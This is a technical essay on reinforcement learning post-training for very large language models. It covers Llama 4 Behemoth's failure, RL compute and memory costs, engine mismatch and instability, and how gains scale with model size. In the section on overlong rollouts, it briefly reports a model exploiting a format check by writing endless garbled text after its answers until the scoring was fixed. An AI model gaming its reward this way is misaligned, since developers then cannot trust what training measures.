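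The same problems can be much easier for a larger model. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models trained with reinforcement learning solved 7% of one held-out set of problems at 0.5 billion parameters, 34% at 7 billion and 61% at 72 billion. On a set this hard, the larger models are closer to the middle range of success rates, where training is useful. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) found a similar pattern in smaller models, where one with 3 billion parameters improved steadily on a difficult set of mathematics problems while one with 0.5 billion made no consistent progress. A larger model can therefore learn from tasks that are too hard for a smaller one, but a recipe that keeps the smaller model's tasks risks training the larger one on problems that are too easy.

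*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports results from using the same recipe on two sets of web-browsing tasks. On eleven tasks that the model had already mastered, the best run gained 3.6 percentage points, which could have been chance. On ten tasks with room to improve, success rose from 20% to 42%. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the recipe was broken or that the model had reached its limit.

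Training only on the hardest tasks does not work either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compared training on all tasks, only medium tasks and only hard tasks, for three models with up to 7 billion parameters. Training only on hard tasks lowered average scores by 1 to 11 points. Medium tasks gave the best results, but they beat the full set by a point or less. If that holds for larger models, filtering by difficulty saves a lot of computing, but skipping it cannot by itself explain a large shortfall unless nearly all the tasks were too easy or too hard.

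*DRIFT* (2026) suggests using tasks that the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, where at least 83.2% of groups give a signal. A developer has to find these tasks by measuring solve rates on the model itself, and repeat the measurement as it improves. For Maverick, Meta alternated between training the model and using it to filter out tasks that had become easy.

### Meta's recipe for Llama 4 Behemoth

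Most of the problems above appear in Meta's April 2025 announcement, which describes how the company post-trained Behemoth. Meta wrote that the model's size required it to "completely overhaul and revamp the recipe". It discarded 95% of the fine-tuning data, compared with 50% for the smaller models.

After the light fine-tuning, Meta ran large-scale reinforcement learning. It found hard tasks using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A task that the model solves 5% of the time has a pass@16 of 56%, while one that it solves 0.1% of the time has a pass@16 of under 2%. A single attempt would probably fail on either task, but the model can learn much only from the first. Meta made the tasks harder as training went on and dropped those with "zero advantage", which give no signal.

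It also mixed tasks from different skills in each batch and reported that this improved mathematics, reasoning and coding. Using a range of system instructions (standing directions given before the user's question) kept the model from losing its ability to follow instructions while it learned to reason.

Meta also had to change its reinforcement learning framework. The earlier one held all the models involved in memory together. The new one ran them asynchronously on separate chips and could give more chips to whichever model was slowest. Meta reported that training efficiency improved about tenfold over previous generations.

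Meta's account is useful evidence that a recipe for smaller models does not carry over to a very large one, because it comes from the team that tried. However, Meta published no experiments that isolate the effect of each change, and a launch announcement is unlikely to report failures. The account also rules out the simplest version of the explanation for Behemoth, that Meta just ran its old recipe on a bigger model. Meta changed the recipe and gave the model a good deal of reinforcement learning. If weak post-training was to blame, the new recipe must still have been inadequate or unfinished.

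### The delay and the end of Behemoth

When the delay became public in May, senior executives were frustrated with the team that had built the Llama 4 models and blamed it for the lack of progress on Behemoth, according to Fortune. The engineers' struggle to improve the model sounds like a problem in post-training, though a weak base model would also be hard to improve. The six weeks since the announcement were also a short time to develop reinforcement learning at that scale.

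In July, a small group at Meta's new Superintelligence Lab, including its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, discussed abandoning Behemoth for a closed model, according to a New York Times report reprinted in part in OODA Loop's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes*. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company had never released everything it developed, BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* reported. By December, people familiar with the company were calling Llama 4's failure a significant reason for Mark Zuckerberg's change of strategy and for a major internal shake-up, according to a CNBC story carried by Newsio (2025).

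The new lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. When VentureBeat asked whether Meta had stopped developing Llama, a spokesperson said only that the current Llama models would remain available.

### Accounts that blame pretraining

*Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), an analysis for the firm SemiAnalysis, gives the most detailed rival account. It attributes the failure mostly to decisions Meta made before or during pretraining, and lists as causes the model's attention mechanism, how it assigned tokens to experts, the quality of its data and poor coordination of experiments.

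Attention lets a model use earlier text when it processes a token. The resources it needs grow with the square of the text's length, so to save memory Behemoth used "chunked" attention, which divides the text into fixed blocks. In most layers, a token can use only earlier tokens in its own block, so the first token of a block has no earlier text to use. If the blocks were 8,000 tokens long, a chain of thought of 20,000 tokens would cross two boundaries, and only the few layers with access to all the earlier text could carry information across them. Patel and colleagues argue that this harmed the model's reasoning, and that Meta did not notice in time because it lacked proper tests for long texts.

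The routing problem concerned how tokens were assigned to Behemoth's 16 experts. In the usual arrangement, each token goes to the expert that suits it best, which can leave some experts with too much work and others with too little training. Behemoth began with the opposite arrangement, in which each expert picks an equal number of tokens from a batch. This keeps the chips equally busy, but several experts may pick the same token while other tokens get less attention. It also works less well in use than in training, because a model writing an answer produces one token at a time, which leaves the experts almost nothing to choose from. Meta therefore switched to the usual arrangement partway through the run, and Patel and colleagues believe the result was meaningfully worse than if it had used that arrangement from the start.

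During the run, Meta also switched from public collections of web data to its own crawler, and had trouble cleaning and deduplicating the new data. According to the analysis, Meta had no leader to choose between competing research directions, and some design choices went into the model without proper tests of their own.

The analysis cites no documents for these claims, and Meta has not confirmed them. But they are specific, and several of the problems would have damaged the base model in ways that post-training could not easily repair. Chunked attention is a particular problem for the post-training explanation. It is a pretraining decision, but its effects would appear when the model tried to reason at length, so from outside they could be mistaken for poor reasoning training. According to the same analysis, Meta was "very far behind on RL and internal evals", so weak post-training may have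 contributed even on this account.

The model may also have been a smaller step up than its two trillion parameters suggest. An outside estimate in *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* puts its pretraining compute only 30% above that of Llama 3 405B. Adjusted for the efficiency of a mixture-of-experts model, that is equivalent to about four times the older model's compute, or a little over half of a tenfold step on the logarithmic scale used in scaling laws. GPT-4.5 was roughly a full tenfold step up from GPT-4. On these figures, a modest gain over earlier Llama models would have been unsurprising even with a sound base model and good post-training.

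Behemoth's lead over GPT-4.5 in Meta's mathematics scores is weak evidence about which base model was better. Meta classed Behemoth as a non-reasoning model but had trained it with reinforcement learning on hard reasoning tasks, which GPT-4.5 had not been through. One would expect a lead in mathematics from that difference alone. Behemoth's pretraining loss would be a better guide, but Meta has not published it.

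Meta's later changes point to faults in both stages. Meta reported in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it had rebuilt its pretraining over nine months, with a new architecture, new optimisation and better data curation, and could now match Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute. If Behemoth's pretraining was as inefficient as Maverick's, its 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be equivalent to less than 5 × 10^24 under the new recipe. Part of that improvement is ordinary progress over a year, and Meta made the comparison with Maverick, not Behemoth. But a tenfold loss in pretraining efficiency would be as large as the whole gain Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models.

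Meta rebuilt its reinforcement learning too. It called large-scale reinforcement learning "notoriously prone to instability" and said its new system delivered "smooth, predictable gains", with success on the training tasks rising in proportion to the logarithm of training steps. The company now fits scaling laws to a series of small models before it trains a bigger one, and each generation is meant to validate the last, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft AI (2026) describes a similar approach for a model with 35 billion active and one trillion total parameters. It combined a framework for scaling up pretraining decisions with a reinforcement learning recipe whose results also improved steadily with the logarithm of compute.

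Behemoth therefore supports the claim that a very large model needs its own post-training recipe, and Meta's account gives some idea of how different that recipe has to be. But this evidence does not show that Behemoth's base model was sound and only needed better post-training. To test that, Meta would have had to apply its new reinforcement learning system to the base model, and it has reported no such experiment.

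## What reinforcement learning costs on a very large model

Meta had to rebuild its reinforcement learning system before it could post-train Behemoth. Reinforcement learning makes demands on computers that pretraining does not, and these demands grow with the model's size. The arithmetic alone seems to require little computing, but memory limits, waiting and traffic between chips can multiply the chip time needed many times over.

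### One training step

A step of reasoning training begins with the model attempting a batch of tasks, several times each. The chips that generate these attempts, called rollouts, run an inference engine, the same type of software that serves a chatbot's users. Ant Group's Ring-1T, an open reasoning model with one trillion total parameters and about 50 billion active, attempted 480 tasks per step, eight times each, according to the Ling Team's *Every Step Evolves* (2025). That makes 3,840 rollouts of up to 65,536 tokens each, or at most 252 million tokens per step.

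The next step is scoring the model's output. A short program can check a mathematics answer, but a coding task requires running the code, and an agent task, in which the model takes many actions with tools, requires a simulated computer or website. Most of these environments run on separate servers without AI chips (Patel and AJ, 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*), so every action involves a round trip between two sets of machines.

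A second program, the training engine, then updates the weights so that the successful rollouts become more likely. Finally, the system copies the new weights to the inference engine, so that the next batch comes from the improved model. A trillion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers take up two terabytes, and the simplest systems copy all of them at every step. The two engines also split the model across their chips differently, so the system has to rearrange the weights as well as move them.

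### Counting the operations

Running a model forwards over one token takes about two operations per active parameter. Working backwards to find the adjustments takes about twice as many again, as Wolfe, in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, explains. Together they make up the six operations per token in the earlier estimate for Behemoth's pretraining, and training on a rollout costs the same per token. Reinforcement learning also has to generate the token first, which takes another two:

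pretraining = 6 × N × D

reinforcement learning = (2 + 6) × N × R × L

Here N is the number of active parameters, D the number of pretraining tokens, R the number of rollouts and L their average length in tokens. Dividing the second line by the first removes N:

share of pretraining = (4 × R × L) / (3 × D)

The example here is a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Moonshot AI used for its open model Kimi K2, and then trained with reinforcement learning on ten million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each. At Ring-1T's batch size, that many rollouts would take about 2,600 steps. The dollar figures below are based on Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour, a round number for illustration. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and the table uses 30% of that, the rate in Epoch AI's worked example of estimating training compute.

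| | 100 billion active parameters | 1 trillion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9 × 10^24 FLOP ($17 million) | 9 × 10^25 FLOP ($167 million) |
| Generating the rollouts | 2 × 10^22 FLOP | 2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Training on the rollouts | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| One reinforcement learning run | 8 × 10^22 FLOP ($0.15 million) | 8 × 10^23 FLOP ($1.5 million) |
| Share of pretraining | 0.9% | 0.9% |
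| Twenty trial runs | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP ($3 million) | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP ($30 million) |

Each reinforcement learning trial takes ten times as much compute on the large model as on the small one, and twenty trials on the large model take nearly twice as much as pretraining the small one. On a cluster like Behemoth's, twenty trials run one after another would take about 15 days for the large model and a day and a half for the small one. A developer who budgets in percentages would see no reason to treat the large model differently, because reinforcement learning takes the same amount of compute relative to pretraining for both.

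The cost of reinforcement learning relative to pretraining rises in proportion to rollout length. Software engineering agent tasks can reach half a million tokens, and ten million rollouts of that length would cost 44% as much as pretraining.

The model also learns less from each token. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a model in pretraining gets a token's worth of information for every token it processes, but in reinforcement learning it may process thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets a result. If each of the ten million rollouts is graded only as right or wrong, the whole run yields at most ten million bits of feedback from 100 billion tokens.

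### What the estimate leaves out

The formula counts every operation equally, but operations spent generating text take far more chip time than those spent on training. During training, the whole text is already available, so the chips can process thousands of tokens at once. In a rollout, the model must generate one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. For each new token, the chips fetch the active weights from memory and do only a little arithmetic with them, so they spend much of their time waiting for data.

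Kimi K3, Moonshot's largest open model, has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, according to *Kimi K3* (2026). LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that inference software adapted for the model generated a single piece of text at about 113 tokens a second. At that speed, a rollout of 65,536 tokens takes almost ten minutes, and running more copies of the model does not shorten it. Adding a small draft model, which predicts several tokens ahead for the large model to check, raised the speed to about 423 tokens a second.

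Generating many rollouts together makes better use of the chips, because each fetch of the weights serves all of them. Memory limits the number of rollouts, because the chips must hold intermediate results for the earlier tokens of each one as well as the weights. LMSYS replayed real coding-agent sessions, many with around 100,000 tokens of history, on eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. In the usual arrangement, the chips had room for 1.5 million tokens of history, and at 16 simultaneous sessions the memory overflowed and the speed collapsed. Dividing the history among the chips made room for 12.2 million tokens, and the system reached 541 tokens a second with 48 sessions.

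Even 541 tokens a second is slow for this hardware. By the formula, that rate on K3 requires about 1.1 × 10^14 operations a second, while eight such chips can do about 2 × 10^16. Generation therefore used about 0.6% of their capacity, not counting the work of reading new input. If generation ran at 0.6% of capacity and training at 30%, one run from the table would take 12% as much chip time as pretraining instead of 0.9%, and twenty trials would take more than twice as much as pretraining. Long agent sessions are a hard case, and short mathematics rollouts are much easier to batch, so the figure for most runs probably lies between these extremes.

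Idle hardware adds to the cost. In the simplest systems, the next step cannot start until the longest rollout has finished. If the average rollout is 10,000 tokens and the longest is 65,536, a slot that generates one average rollout and then waits is busy only 15% of the time.

Agent tasks make the wait longer, because the model pauses while a program runs or a web page loads. Patel and AJ report that computer-use tasks often last several hours. If each training step had to wait two hours for its slowest task, 1,000 steps would take 83 days, no matter how many chips the developer had.

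### The argument for rack-scale machines

Nesov's argument that GPT-4.5 was released before suitable machines were available depends on a guess at the model's size. Nesov assumed three months of pretraining on 100,000 H100s at 40% of capacity, which comes to about 3 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or up to twice that in 8-bit. Nesov also assumed that one parameter in eight was active and that a well-proportioned model of this type is trained on about 120 tokens per active parameter. If N is the number of active parameters, setting 6 × N × 120N equal to 5 × 10^26 gives an N of about 830 billion, and so nearly 7 trillion parameters in total.

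The racks Nesov had in mind were Nvidia's GB200 NVL72s, in which very fast links connect 72 chips. Ordinary servers have eight chips each, so a developer has to spread a model of this size over several of them. The table gives the number of machines needed to hold the weights, excluding the memory for rollouts in progress.

| Machine | Memory | For 7 trillion parameters in 8-bit | For 7 trillion parameters in 4-bit |
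|---|---|---|---|
| Server with 8 H100s | 0.64 TB | 11 | 6 |
| Server with 8 H200s | 1.1 TB | 7 | 4 |
| Server with 8 B200s | 1.5 TB | 5 | 3 |
| Server with 8 B300s | 2.2 TB | 4 | 2 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 13.7 TB | 1 | 1 |

A model of this size would only just have fitted on five B200 servers. The bigger problem is communication, because chips that share a model have to combine their partial results many times for each token. A chip in an NVL72 rack can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, while a 400-gigabit network card, a common way to connect separate servers, carries 50 gigabytes a second.

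K3 generates 113 tokens a second, which leaves little time for network delays. Each token takes 8.8 milliseconds, or about 48 microseconds for each of K3's 185 layers of attention and experts. If a slower network added 10 microseconds at each layer, generation would slow by about a fifth. LMSYS's engineers gained 68 tokens a second by tuning K3, and 28 of those came from faster communication between chips, even though the chips already had a rack's fast links.

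Developers have since used reinforcement learning on models of one to three trillion parameters without racks. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes training a version of Ant Group's trillion-parameter model on 320 H200s. Moonshot says it trained K2's successor on clusters of H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with ordinary network links between servers (quoted in Lockwood, *Kimi K2.5*). That statement covers training in general, and Moonshot may have generated the rollouts on other machines. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes training all of K3's weights at the company Applied Compute on servers with eight B300s each. Generation would have needed four servers with the weights in 16-bit, but in 4-bit it ran well on two and could fit on one.

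These runs do not contradict Nesov's estimate that the practical limit for eight-chip servers is one to three trillion parameters. They also involved far less arithmetic per token, since K3 has an eighth of the active parameters that Nesov attributed to GPT-4.5. Generation at 4-bit precision also depends on preparing the model for it. Moonshot trained K3 to tolerate low precision as part of its post-training, according to a set of research notes on the release, also titled *Kimi K3*.

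However, OpenAI served GPT-4.5 to the public from launch day, so it had machines that could generate text with the model at scale. At the launch price of $150 per million output tokens, the 100 billion tokens in the example would have cost $15 million per run, or $300 million for twenty trials. The formula gives only about $370,000 per run for generation on a trillion-active-parameter model. OpenAI's price may have included a large margin, but low chip use could account for much of the fortyfold gap.

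The hardware specifications therefore support a weaker claim than Nesov's. In early 2025, OpenAI could probably have given a 7-trillion-parameter model some reasoning training on eight-chip servers, but the training would have been slow, and repeating it to find a good recipe would have been very expensive. Racks would have made the training cheaper. Nesov's size estimate is also a guess, and a smaller GPT-4.5 would have been easier to train.

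### Moving the weights

In July 2025, Moonshot was among the first to describe reinforcement learning on an open model of a trillion parameters, Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters. Moonshot ran the training and inference engines on the same chips, with each engine freeing the chips while the other ran.

Getting new weights into the inference engine was the hard part. Moonshot broadcast the complete set to every machine, and each machine kept only the parts it needed. If every machine had read the weights from shared storage, the network would have had to carry several petabytes a second to keep the delay small. Broadcasting moves several times more data than necessary, but the machines spend less time coordinating, and Moonshot found it faster than sending each machine only its own parts. A full update took less than 30 seconds.

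The Ling Team took the opposite approach for Ring-1T and sent each machine only the parts it needed, directly from machine to machine. It reports updates in under ten seconds. The two companies used different clusters, so their times are weak evidence of which method is better, but both are short compared with the minutes that long rollouts take.

A transfer can also appear to succeed while the rollouts come from the wrong model. K3 repeatedly multiplies two sets of weights together, so inference engines compute the product once when they load the model and store it. Feng and Bertoncini found that the stored product did not change when new weights arrived, which silently corrupted their rollouts until they recomputed it after every transfer. LMSYS's engineers checked for such faults by choosing one rollout at the start and scoring it with both the training and inference engines at every step.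 The two scores move together if the new weights reach the inference engine.

### Keeping the chips busy

Moonshot also dealt with the wait for long rollouts by pausing any that had not finished by the end of a step and resuming them in the next one. For agent tasks, it ran many rollouts at once so that chips could work on some while others waited for a program to respond.

The Ling Team gave each step a token budget. Once the finished rollouts reach the budget, the training engine updates the weights, and the inference engine later continues the unfinished rollouts with the new model. Rollouts that stay unfinished for too many steps are dropped. This made generation about 2.5 times as fast and the whole step about 1.5 times as fast, with about the same rewards and benchmark scores. These speedups imply that generation took about 56% of each step before the change and a third after it.

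Fully asynchronous systems go further and send out new weights while the model is still writing. A single rollout can then contain text from several versions of the model, a problem known as policy staleness. According to SemiAnalysis, reinforcement learning tolerates some staleness, but the model learns less well from very stale rollouts. SemiAnalysis still considers synchronous training too wasteful to be practical at scale. This gives developers of slow, large models one more setting to tune, because the weights may change many times during a long rollout.

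### Unstable training

The most serious fault in the Ant Group runs came from using two engines that round numbers differently. As a result, the engines assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when their weights are identical. The model turns raw scores into probabilities by taking an exponential, which magnifies rounding errors in the scores. An error of 0.1 in a raw score changes the exponential by about 10%, and an error of 1 changes it by a factor of about 2.7.

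Reinforcement learning uses these probabilities to decide how much each token affects the update. The Ling Team found that the mismatch grew during training, and derived conditions under which each step increases it by at least a fixed proportion. The errors also accumulate over long rollouts. Mixture-of-experts models are especially prone to them because a small difference can send a token to a different expert.

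The Ring-1T team discarded every token whose probability in the training engine was less than half or more than five times its probability in the inference engine. This kept training stable, although the team acknowledges that some mismatch remains. Tang and colleagues later compared the method with others on a model with 104 billion total parameters. Training collapsed within about 800 steps without a correction, but lasted until about step 2,700 with the Ring-1T method.

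Tang and colleagues' own correction kept training stable throughout. The usual calculation compares the current model's probabilities with those of the older version that generated the rollout, taking both from the inference engine. They took the current model's probabilities from the training engine instead, so the comparison also captures the difference between engines. They added a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, and used 32-bit precision in the two places where the model computes exponentials.

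Feng and Bertoncini found about the same mismatch on K3 whether the inference engine used 4-bit or 16-bit weights. They suspect this is because K3 stores only 47% of its active parameters in 4-bit, compared with about 97% for GLM 5.2, another popular open model. The result might not hold for a model with a different design.

These faults also occur in smaller models. The 104-billion-parameter model collapsed too, and the Ling Team first tested its correction on a model with fewer than 17 billion parameters. But the faults cost more to discover in larger models. A run that fails at step 2,700 has taken about as many steps as the entire ten-million-rollout run in the example, and that many steps would cost at least $1.5 million on the trillion-active-parameter model.

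### Rollouts that grow too long

Long rollouts are expensive, and reinforcement learning tends to make them longer. Tang and colleagues found that a common way of adding up the training signal favours long answers, and that the model's answers kept getting longer even on problems it already solved at the first attempt. When they doubled the maximum length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, responses became nearly twice as long but scores improved only marginally. By the formula, the longer responses nearly double the cost.

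To deal with this, they started training with a limit of 4,000 tokens and doubled it every 800 steps until it reached 64,000. Over the first 3,200 steps, the average limit was less than a quarter of the final one. Partway through, they also collected the shortest correct rollouts, had the model cut redundant passages, and retrained the base model on the result. This shortened the answers and removed the accumulated mismatch between the engines. For the next stage, they changed the training signal so that it no longer favoured length. Moonshot used a simpler remedy for K2, setting a token limit for each type of task and penalising rollouts that exceeded it.

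An early version of the format check also caused trouble, because the model learned to write endless garbled text after its answer. It stopped only when the scoring rules withheld credit from rollouts that did not end properly. Tang and colleagues limited training rollouts to 64,000 tokens because they lacked the hardware for longer ones, though they believe that longer rollouts would improve the model's mathematics.

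### Memory and measured speeds

The training engine needs far more memory than the weights take up. Feng and Bertoncini's system originally kept 12 bytes of working data for each parameter in the servers' ordinary memory, on top of the two-byte weights on the chips. For K3, those 12 bytes per parameter come to about 34 terabytes. Processing the updates in small portions eliminated most of a buffer that had used four bytes per parameter.

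Feng and Bertoncini found a larger memory saving in one small function inside K3's experts. The standard software kept six full copies of the function's intermediate results, which took up more than 100 gigabytes on each chip. By storing only the input and recomputing the rest, they freed about 90 of the chip's 270 gigabytes. Together, the two changes reduced the number of chips needed for one copy of the trainer by about 40%.

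Saving the training state was also slow. A full copy was about 28 terabytes, and data could be written to shared storage at only 5 to 6 gigabytes a second, so each save would have taken 75 to 90 minutes. Writing directly to storage, without the usual temporary copy in memory, was 2.2 times as fast on one storage system and 4.4 times as fast on another. With these changes, Feng and Bertoncini completed 50 steps of training a coding agent within a day, an average of at most 29 minutes per step.

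LMSYS's engineers avoided much of the work by training adapters, small sets of extra weights, and keeping K3's own weights fixed, so they had to send only the adapters to the inference engine. Even so, generation needed up to 225 gibibytes of memory on each chip and training needed about 155. Each chip holds 277, so the training and inference engines had to take turns. On 64 GB300s, the run completed 60 steps in 12 hours.

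Each of those steps used 64 rollouts of at most 4,096 tokens, or at most 16 million tokens over the whole run. By the formula, that is about 1.3 × 10^19 operations, or 0.2% of what the chips could have done in 12 hours. A production run would be much more efficient, because this one was a demonstration with tiny batches and regular tests of the model. Still, the demonstration shows that a working system can fall far short of the 30% assumed in the cost estimate.

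Tang and colleagues trained a model with 63 billion active parameters on 320 chips. At 30% of capacity, those chips could complete the ten-million-rollout run for a model of that size in about six days. If generation ran at the 0.6% measured in K3's agent sessions, the same run would take about 80 days.

Tang and colleagues trained the trillion-parameter model for thousands of steps, but they lacked the computing power to compare methods and settings on it. They ran all those comparisons on the 104-billion-parameter model, which has 7.4 billion active parameters, so a trial takes about an eighth as many operations as on the larger model. One finding from the smaller model did not hold for the larger one. The smaller model needed a specially designed reward before it would lay out its reasoning clearly and check its own work, while the trillion-parameter model learned to do both without one.

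## Whether a larger base model gains more from reinforcement learning

Tang and colleagues' two models are limited evidence that a larger base model gains more from reinforcement learning. If that holds generally, GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released without reasoning training, could probably have improved a lot with it. If larger bases gain less, it lost little by not having that training. No developer has published an experiment that gives the same training to a base of GPT-4.5's size and to a much smaller one, but researchers have run versions of it on models with up to 72 billion parameters.

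### DeepSeek's large and small models

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the best-known early comparison in January 2025. It applied reinforcement learning to its V3 base model, which has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones, without supervised fine-tuning first. Each of the 10,400 steps used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million rollouts in all. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the resulting model, R1-Zero, solved 77.9% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American secondary school students, up from 15.6% before the training.

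DeepSeek also tried training small models directly, but got better results from distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one's worked answers. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the distilled models learned from about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek prepared with R1. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the work, allows a comparison of base models and methods. For R1-Zero, it uses 71.0%, the score DeepSeek first published.

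| Starting model | Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 base | Reinforcement learning | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5 base, 32 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5 base, 32 billion | Distillation from R1 | 72.6% |
| MiMo base, 7 billion | Reinforcement learning | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | Reinforcement learning | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | Distillation from R1 | 55.5% |
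| The distilled 7-billion model above | Further reinforcement learning | 69.8% |

After direct reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 24 points below the much larger V3. Distillation then raised the same small base to 72.6%, so it was big enough to hold the ability, but reinforcement learning had not brought it out. This would make sense if a larger base produces good reasoning by chance more often, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen what appears in the rollouts.

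The later rows weaken any simple rule about size. MiMo, a 7-billion-parameter model from the electronics company Xiaomi, beat DeepSeek's directly trained 32-billion model and finished 13 points ahead of another directly trained 7-billion model. The AIME has only 30 problems, so gaps of a few points mean little, but 13 points is about four problems. The bases in the table come from different companies and learned from different data, and DeepSeek may also have tuned its recipe more carefully on its own flagship.

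### The same training at different sizes

A cleaner test keeps the model family and the recipe fixed. For *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, researchers trained 63 models on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, using seven sizes of Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each configuration three times and measured the share of held-out problems that the model got wrong, L. The results fit

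log L = −k × log C + E

k = K / (1 + N₀/N)

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, N is the model's size, and E, K and N₀ are fitted numbers (E also varies with size). The slope k measures how efficiently a model learns. With a k of 0.1, ten times as much compute leaves 79% of the errors, and with a k of 0.2 it leaves 63%.

Larger models started with fewer errors and also had a higher learning efficiency, k, so they learned faster. But k approaches a limit as models grow. A model of size N₀ has half the maximum efficiency, one nine times as large has 90%, and one ninety times as large has 99%. In the Qwen2.5 models, the gains in efficiency began to shrink beyond 32 billion parameters. At equal compute, the 32-billion model was ahead of the 72-billion one early in training because it could complete more steps. The same type of curve also fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70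 billion parameters very closely.

On this curve, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about the same fraction of errors from a base of GPT-4.5's size as from one a tenth as large. The larger model's final lead would come from its better starting point. This is close to the normal-returns account, but it still means that GPT-4.5 could have made the same proportional gains from reinforcement learning as a smaller model, and OpenAI had not obtained them.

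The training recipe may have caused some of the flattening. The researchers used the same learning rate at every size and ordered the problems by how often a 7-billion-parameter model solved them. Both choices could have suited the 72-billion-parameter model less well than the mid-sized models, and this kind of mismatch is the proposed explanation for disappointing large models.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a curve that levels off. Much of their work took place at Meta and used more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. Their formula is

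R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

where R is the success rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model has made 80% of its gain at four times M and 90% at nine times M.

They then gave the same recipe to Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters. Scout passed the 8-billion model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute and had a much higher ceiling. Scout also differs from the smaller model in architecture and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The result is still relevant to Behemoth, another Llama 4 model, because it showed, six months after the family's weak launch, that at least one member responded well to reinforcement learning.

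The recipe changed the ceiling too. Calculating the model's output scores (logits) in 32-bit precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs differed by about 0.02. Some methods that looked better at small budgets ended up worse at large ones. For example, allowing rollouts of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher ceiling. This matters most for very large models, because a developer who can run only short trials is likely to pick the recipe that starts fast. Khatri and colleagues left it to future work to find a scaling law that includes pretraining compute.

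### Dividing compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning

In July 2026, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave such a law for language models trained to play chess. Chess made it possible to vary both pretraining and post-training with little compute. The models first learned to predict moves from human games, then to write out possible continuations before choosing one. Finally, they were trained with reinforcement learning on puzzles, where a rollout earned a reward only if every move was right. The reinforcement learning experiments covered 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length, on models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters.

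The fitted law for the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt is

score = f(pretraining loss) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

where C is again reinforcement learning compute and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The function f rises as the loss falls. The slope g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C, and it depends on the amount of pretraining data and, more weakly, on the model's size.

Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same reinforcement learning, and the ranking by loss predicted scores better as training went on, with the correlation rising from 0.93 to 0.99. Models with more pretraining data also improved faster, but only slightly. When Shen and colleagues refitted the law with one model size left out each time, ten times as much pretraining data added between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points to the slope. Over a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning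 compute, the model with more data would extend its lead by three or four points.

They also calculated the best way to divide a fixed budget. With little compute, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because reinforcement learning achieves little on a weak base. The best share for reinforcement learning rises with the budget, from about 20% when the best model size is 50 million parameters to about 28% when it is 680 million. For a base that cost $200 million to pretrain, these shares would mean spending between $50 million and $78 million on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's typical figure for post-training before reasoning models was $2 million. Chess experiments are not a sound basis for budgeting a frontier model, but the direction of the result favours the explanation, since the largest models would need the largest share of reinforcement learning and GPT-4.5 had no reasoning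 training.

An experiment outside chess had a similar result. Shen and colleagues pretrained a language model with one billion parameters, mostly on mathematical text, and saved 14 versions of it at points between 10 and 200 billion tokens. After the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the versions with more pretraining scored higher and improved faster. All 14 versions had the same number of parameters, so the experiment tested the effect of the amount of pretraining but not of model size.

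When compute is limited, the larger model is not always the better choice. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters using matched amounts of compute. A larger model needs more compute per token, so the same total allowed fewer rollouts and fewer updates, and the best model size depended on how they divided the rest of the compute. The runs are weak evidence about training with much more compute because they used only two rollouts per task. When the reward is simply right or wrong, the model learns nothing from at least half of such pairs, by the formula for tasks that give no signal.

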